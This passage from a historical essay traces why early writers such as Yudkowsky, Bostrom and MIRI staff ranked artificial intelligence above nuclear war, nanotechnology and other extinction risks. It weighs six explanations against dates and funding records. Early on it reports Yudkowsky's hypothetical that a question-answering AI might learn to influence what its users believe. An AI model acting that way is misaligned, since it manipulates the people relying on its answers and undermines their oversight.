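Muehlhauser agreed with many of the complaints about the institute's competence and admitted that its arguments were often vague. One complaint was about a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He answered that the institute was hiring a bookkeeper and wanted an outside audit, but needed donations to pay for them.

Yudkowsky replied separately about tools. He argued that a tool able to solve hard problems would produce answers that people could not check. If it recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, nobody could work out unaided how the protein would fold. If it were told to prefer plans that users understood, it might choose plans because they were easy to explain, or learn to influence what users believed. He concluded that building a tool would require the same safety specialists as building an agent.

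He also denied that software normally waits for permission. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. To show that the institute had not ignored an idea everyone else found natural, he listed other experts who each proposed a different "obvious" answer to the danger, including Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. With this he answered the charge of negligence better than the proposal itself, which might be sound even if nobody had thought of it. Companies have since built many systems that act on computers on their own, so tools did not remain the rule as firmly as Karnofsky expected.

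Karnofsky thanked both men in the comments on Muehlhauser's reply but did not withdraw his main criticism. He wrote that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive the organisation and its team should be. Years later he changed his mind about how important the subject was and made the risks of artificial intelligence the focus of his work.

### How few people held the view

Of the writers discussed above, only Yudkowsky, Anissimov and Muehlhauser had clearly ranked artificial intelligence first by the end of 2013, and all three had worked for the Singularity Institute. The institute, which became MIRI that year, had a budget of $541,080 in 2009, and Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in their 2010 paper that it was "too small" to do all the necessary research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked who was doing what. The answer was that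 Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled administration and workshops, Yudkowsky was planning to describe open problems, perhaps on Facebook, and a researcher called Paul was developing some mathematics from a workshop the year before.

The literature was small. *So You Want to Save the World*, a guide on the LessWrong forum, recommended five articles that newcomers could read in a few hours. Three were by authors from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute, and the other two were by Chalmers and Omohundro. Muehlhauser wrote in his MIRI post on Posner that the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition" dominated the topic.

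The view had some support outside these institutes. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general artificial intelligence at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. He endorsed Yudkowsky's warnings but did not compare the danger from machines with the danger from disease. Supporters also cited Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as impressive backers. Karnofsky had looked for public statements from both and found none that endorsed the institute's specific arguments.

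Scientific American's reviewer, Baum, wrote in 2013 that the argument that artificial intelligence outranks other threats had appeared almost only in science fiction and among "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts." He added that most artificial intelligence researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. Baum was an unpaid adviser to MIRI and an acquaintance of Barrat, but he did not fully share the circle's view. In 2014 Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had run the Oxford survey with him, still called nuclear war the biggest direct threat and expected the danger from biotechnology to grow in the near future.

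In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman (2015), who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period was more certain to happen, but ranked it below machines because it was unlikely to kill every human being.

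## Why artificial intelligence rose: the explanations tested

Artificial intelligence ranked fourth among the sudden extinctions Bostrom listed in 2002, but Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues put it first between 2008 and 2012. Wider interest came from about 2014, and Altman's 2015 statement belongs to that period. An explanation may therefore account for the early rise within a small circle, the later spread, or both.

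The table sets out six common explanations. A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates alone can weaken some of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | When the change came |
|---|---|---|
| Other hazards lost ground | Nanotechnology and physics disasters fall in the lists after their setbacks | 2003–2004 and 2008 |
| The standard changed from deaths to permanent loss | Artificial intelligence rises wherever authors adopt the new standard | 2002, spreading after 2009 |
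| The arguments became clearer | People who read the new arguments rank machines higher than earlier writers did | 2001 to 2014 |
| Machines improved | Opinions shift after the new results | 2011 and 2012 |
| Institutes and donors promoted the subject | Machines rank first among people close to the institutes | From 2000, with much more money after 2014 |
| Nuclear and biological risks already had experts | Newcomers work on machines even if they think other hazards likelier | Mostly after 2009 |

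### Nanotechnology after 2003

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel prize for his part in discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that Drexler's molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He said that a machine that placed atoms one by one would need too many "fingers" to fit in the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. The two men debated this in letters that the journalist Rudy Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

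Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that this method could not make a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler then described a factory without enzymes, in which computers, conveyors and tiny positioning devices bring molecules together in the right alignment. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and told Drexler he was living in "a pretend world".

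Neither man conceded, but Smalley's view prevailed in practice. He was motivated partly by chemistry and partly by his belief that talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Baum mentions Joy's essay as an example of such talk. According to the blog Nanobot (2003), government and business embraced Smalley's position because it was convenient, without carefully studying its merits. The New Atlantis (2004) held that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. In a letter reproduced on the Foresight Institute's page *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler complained that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still reported "little consensus" about whether the technology was feasible.

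Drexler himself came to play down grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that factories that cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient than self-copying machines. Engineers would then have no reason to build machines that might escape. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that fear of runaway machines had diverted attention from more serious matters, including strategic competition. He did not withdraw his concern about weapons, and in 2003 he had still described the dangers of molecular manufacturing as of "first-rank importance" to the security of the world.

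Drexler's retreat on grey goo does not seem to explain the rise of artificial intelligence, because nanotechnology did not fall in the lists soon after 2004. The Oxford volume gave it a chapter in 2008, that year's survey put nanotechnology weapons level with superintelligence, and Bostrom still named it beside machine intelligence in 2013. The survey's low figure for a nanotechnology accident, 0.5 per cent, does fit the retreat. But Bostrom had already ranked misuse five places above the accident in 2002, so the low figure may have nothing to do with Drexler's change of emphasis.

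The setback fits the later period better. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a technology still at an early stage and a literature dominated by older, speculative papers. A hazard with no new evidence for twenty years is likely to lose readers to one with new evidence, even if nobody has shown the first to be impossible.

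### Colliders and nuclear war

In June 2008, shortly before the Large Hadron Collider started up, CERN published a new safety review by a group of physicists. They repeated the cosmic-ray argument and addressed a gap in it. A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, but one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The reviewers pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones and have survived for billions of years. They concluded that the collider posed no danger.

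The review probably reassured some people, but it came too late to explain much of artificial intelligence's rise, because by 2003 Bostrom and Rees already considered physics disasters unlikely.

Nuclear war lost more ground to artificial intelligence than either technology did. Bostrom ranked it above superintelligence in 2002, but the Oxford respondents thought it one-fifth as likely to cause extinction. Complacency after the Cold War does not seem to explain the change, because specialists were becoming more worried. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists, sets its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight when it thinks the danger of catastrophe has grown. Beard and Bronson report in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023) that the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, seven in 2003 and three in 2015.

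### Counting survivors

Beard and Bronson also cite a 2013 estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 had been 61 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent a year. A reader could accept that figure and still rank nuclear war well below superintelligence, because most people would probably survive the war. On this explanation, nuclear war fell in the rankings because writers had begun to ask whether humanity could recover.

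The Oxford survey supports this explanation. Artificial intelligence ranked near the bottom when the question was about a million deaths and joint first when it was about extinction, a change that required no new facts about machines.

However, this standard existed before artificial intelligence rose in the rankings. Leslie wrote about extinction in 1996, and Bostrom gave his definition in the same paper in which he ranked superintelligence fourth. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who publicised nuclear winter in the 1980s, had treated the loss of future generations as a reason to fear nuclear war. He calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people might yet be born. Beard and Torres compare this figure with Bostrom's much larger ones, which are based on people settling other stars.

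The timing of artificial intelligence's rise fits the spread of the standard but not its invention. Beard and Torres date the field's beginning as a unified subject to Bostrom's 2002 paper, and its rapid growth to the years after 2009, when the effective altruism movement took it up. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of them concluded that most of the people they could help had not been born yet.

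Adopting Bostrom's definition of existential risk was also a choice about values. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that the definition leaves out genocide, slavery and world war because humanity survives them. They point to his 2013 paper, where he remarks in the caption to a graph of world population that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". They argue that genocide should count even on Bostrom's terms, because its perpetrators try to permanently change what human beings can be. If they are right, the catalogues left out a hazard with a long historical record while including several that had never occurred. Adding genocide would not show that superintelligence belongs lower on the list.

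### Clearer arguments

Rees had read Vinge and Kurzweil by 2003 and was unimpressed. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote his description of the two men as "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Burden et al. think his scepticism was reasonable at the time, because nobody had yet supported the grand claims with a formal framework or observations. They write that in the 2000s writers began to apply decision theory to advanced machines, treating such a machine as an agent that chooses whichever action best serves its goal.

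The timing fits the early rise well. Yudkowsky drafted his chapter in 2006, Omohundro described the drives in 2008 and Bostrom published his two theses in 2012. The first rankings appeared in the same years.

The Singularity Institute's history is further evidence. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to build a safe advanced machine, because he thought such a machine could do enormous good. The institute later stopped trying to hasten the technology and concentrated on its dangers, though Burden and his co-authors cannot date the change exactly. Yudkowsky now considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. People seldom give up a project they founded an institute to pursue unless something has persuaded them, and the arguments are the most obvious explanation.

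The arguments about goals concern what a superintelligent machine would do if somebody built one, but a ranking also depends on how likely it is that somebody will. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance of such a machine this century and a 4 per cent chance that it would end humanity. The total risk is 2 per cent. If the new arguments raise the 4 per cent to 10 per cent, the total becomes 5 per cent, which could move machines past several other hazards. For a reader who thinks the machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, the same change would barely affect the total.

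The arguments became clearer but remained disputed. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Brundage judged Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) much clearer and more rigorous than earlier conference papers, edited volumes and journalism, but thought it left the likelihood of a sudden takeover unresolved. Hanson continued to doubt that one project could outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might face the same complexity barrier as brains, which could explain why whales and elephants are not cleverer than people despite their larger brains. If *Superintelligence* was the first rigorous statement of the case, it appeared six years after Yudkowsky had ranked the danger first.

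### Watson and the image-recognition result

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In autumn 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Allowed five guesses per picture, it missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Neural networks had existed for decades, but hardware had become fast enough to train large ones.

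Yudkowsky's chapter and the Oxford survey are from 2008, so neither Watson nor the image-recognition contest can have influenced them. Muehlhauser replied to Karnofsky after Watson but a few months before the contest. None of his reasons depended on Watson, and he could have given them in 2008.

The results also did not immediately change the minds of people who had been less worried. In 2014 Rees still cited computers' trouble telling a dog from a cat, although machines had just improved so much at this kind of task. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in the new methods, all played down the risk, according to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who entered the field because of the 2012 result. Hinton and Bengio became prominent critics only in 2023, after chatbots had reached the public.

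Progress in AI probably matters more to what happened after 2014. Burden and his co-authors reproduce an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2010, then about every 5.7 months until around 2015. Over five years, the older rate gives roughly a sixfold increase and the newer one about a 1,500-fold increase. This growth gave people who had dismissed thinking machines as remote a reason to reconsider, and those who did found an existing literature on the danger.

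### Institutes and donors

The Singularity Institute was very small when its staff first ranked artificial intelligence above everything else. In February 2011 its representatives told GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, who therefore supplied between a third and a half of its income.

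Thiel funded the work, but that does not show he accepted the institute's ranking. Tallinn is a clearer case because he also helped found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most to address the danger.

Most of the money came after the ranking. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping artificial intelligence safe, about twenty times the Singularity Institute's earlier annual spending, and $1.5 million of it went to a centre led by Bostrom. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists lifetime totals of about $1.6 million from Tallinn and $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who had criticised the institute in 2012, co-founded Open Philanthropy.

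Small sums may still have mattered a great deal early on, because they paid Yudkowsky to write full time and the online communities he helped create spread his work. He and Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it. When GiveWell first discussed the institute, in *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer knew about the subject only from these two sites and from talking to Vassar. An outsider who wanted to learn about the danger from machines in 2010 was likely to hear about it from people who thought it was the greatest danger.

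Nanotechnology also had a comparable group championing it as a hazard, though particle accelerators did not. Supporters of this explanation sometimes claim that none of the other new hazards did. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for advanced technologies, and Phoenix's centre worked on the risks. Phoenix spoke at the Oxford conference in 2008, and in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he discussed molecular manufacturing with an Oxford researcher as a potential global catastrophic risk. Nanotechnology had organisations and a conference audience before the Singularity Institute existed.

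The difference may come from the two groups' incentives. Drexler believed that fear of grey goo was damaging research he wanted, so he had a reason to play down the accident. The Singularity Institute had stopped trying to build an AI, and its supporters gave money because they were worried, so it had a reason to stress the danger. These incentives would have applied after about 2004, though nobody seems to have documented their effect.

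### Hazards that already had experts

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published its first issue four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Their groundwork helped produce treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. A newcomer to arms control in 2010 would have joined a field with decades of experience, thousands of specialists and treaties to defend, while only a few people worked on superintelligence.

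Effective altruists choose problems by asking how important each is, how neglected it is, and how much extra effort would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazard A has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and 1,000 people working on it, while hazard B has a 5 per cent chance and 10 people. If the good each new worker does is proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it, a newcomer does fifty times as much good on B, even though A is twice as dangerous. Beard and Torres write that many effective altruists put the control of superintelligence first for reasons like these, and not necessarily because they thought it the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

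This explains how a hazard could attract workers without anyone raising their estimate of its probability. The number of workers and the probability are easy to confuse because people who spend their careers on a subject write most of the papers on it, and readers may take the number of papers as a sign of the danger.

Neglect alone does not distinguish artificial intelligence from other hazards, however. Few people worked on nanotechnology or collider accidents either, and Beard and Torres report that effective altruists judged catastrophic biological risks to need more resources too. Measures of neglect also depend on the search terms used. Bostrom often pointed out that a database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide.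 Searches for nuclear war or pandemics also turn up large literatures, whose authors did not use Bostrom's terms.

The movement grew up after 2009, so this reasoning cannot account for Yudkowsky's position, which was already public.

### Transhumanism and the historians

Beard and Torres connect the early ranking to the hopes of transhumanists. The technologies that transhumanists hoped would improve people could also destroy everyone, so the people who thought most about the benefits were among the first to see the harm. On this account, the first researchers were a small network who concentrated on a few technological hazards because those were the technologies they cared about. Beard and Torres suspect that later funding through effective altruism may have led some people to keep their criticisms to themselves.

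The transhumanist explanation fits Yudkowsky, who set out to build the kind of machine he later feared, and Bostrom, who in 2002 wanted superintelligence developed early. It explains the change in ranking less well. Bostrom was already a transhumanist when he ranked nanotechnology first, and Kurzweil shared many of the same hopes but never became nearly as afraid. Leslie and Posner were outside the movement, yet both listed artificial intelligence among the dangers. Transhumanism can explain why artificial intelligence appeared on these lists, and perhaps why it was prominent, but something else must explain why it rose.

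A defender of the early writers can also reply that the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true. People who hoped to build such a machine had studied it more closely than most, and might have noticed a real danger first. Beard and Torres accept the general point, writing that the field's narrow values limited its reach without necessarily undermining the truth of its claims. Their history is therefore a reason to discount agreement among members of the network, but it does not show that the members were wrong.

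Beard and Bronson focus on nuclear weapons and the environment, and mention artificial intelligence as one of several "disruptive technologies". They also draw on Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) and Torres's book about human extinction for a longer history, in which the discovery of fossils and the decline of religious belief made it possible to imagine that humanity could simply end. That history helps to explain why anyone wrote these catalogues, but it explains much less about the order of their entries. Fear of machines was also much older than the catalogues, since the novelist Samuel Butler had described self-improving machines as a threat in 1863.

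Their chapter also shows how local the rise was. The Bulletin moved its clock to three minutes to midnight in 2015 because relations between the United States and Russia had worsened, nuclear states were renewing their arsenals, and governments had no adequate plan for climate change. Artificial intelligence was not among the main reasons, although Altman's statement dates from the same year.

### Causes that arrived together

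For the years up to 2012, the dates count against progress in machines, the CERN review and the retreat on nanotechnology as explanations. The adoption of a standard based on extinction, the new arguments and the existence of the Singularity Institute all fit the dates, but their effects are hard to separate because the same few people supplied them. Yudkowsky wrote much of the argument, founded the Singularity Institute and helped to start the blogs, while Bostrom wrote the definition, ran the Oxford institute and co-edited the book in which Yudkowsky's chapter appeared.

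If the arguments alone had been enough, some readers with no tie to the Singularity Institute should have ranked artificial intelligence first by 2013. But the clear examples all come from people who had worked there. Karnofsky, who studied the case as an outsider, remained unconvinced for years. This suggests that belonging to the institute mattered, though it may also mean that people convinced by the arguments went to work there and that few others had read them.

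After 2012 the causes came even closer together in time. Neural networks improved rapidly, *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the first large donations followed within a year. Burden and his co-authors think the book's publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding, but they also credit the progress in neural networks. Altman, writing in 2015, could have been responding to any of these.
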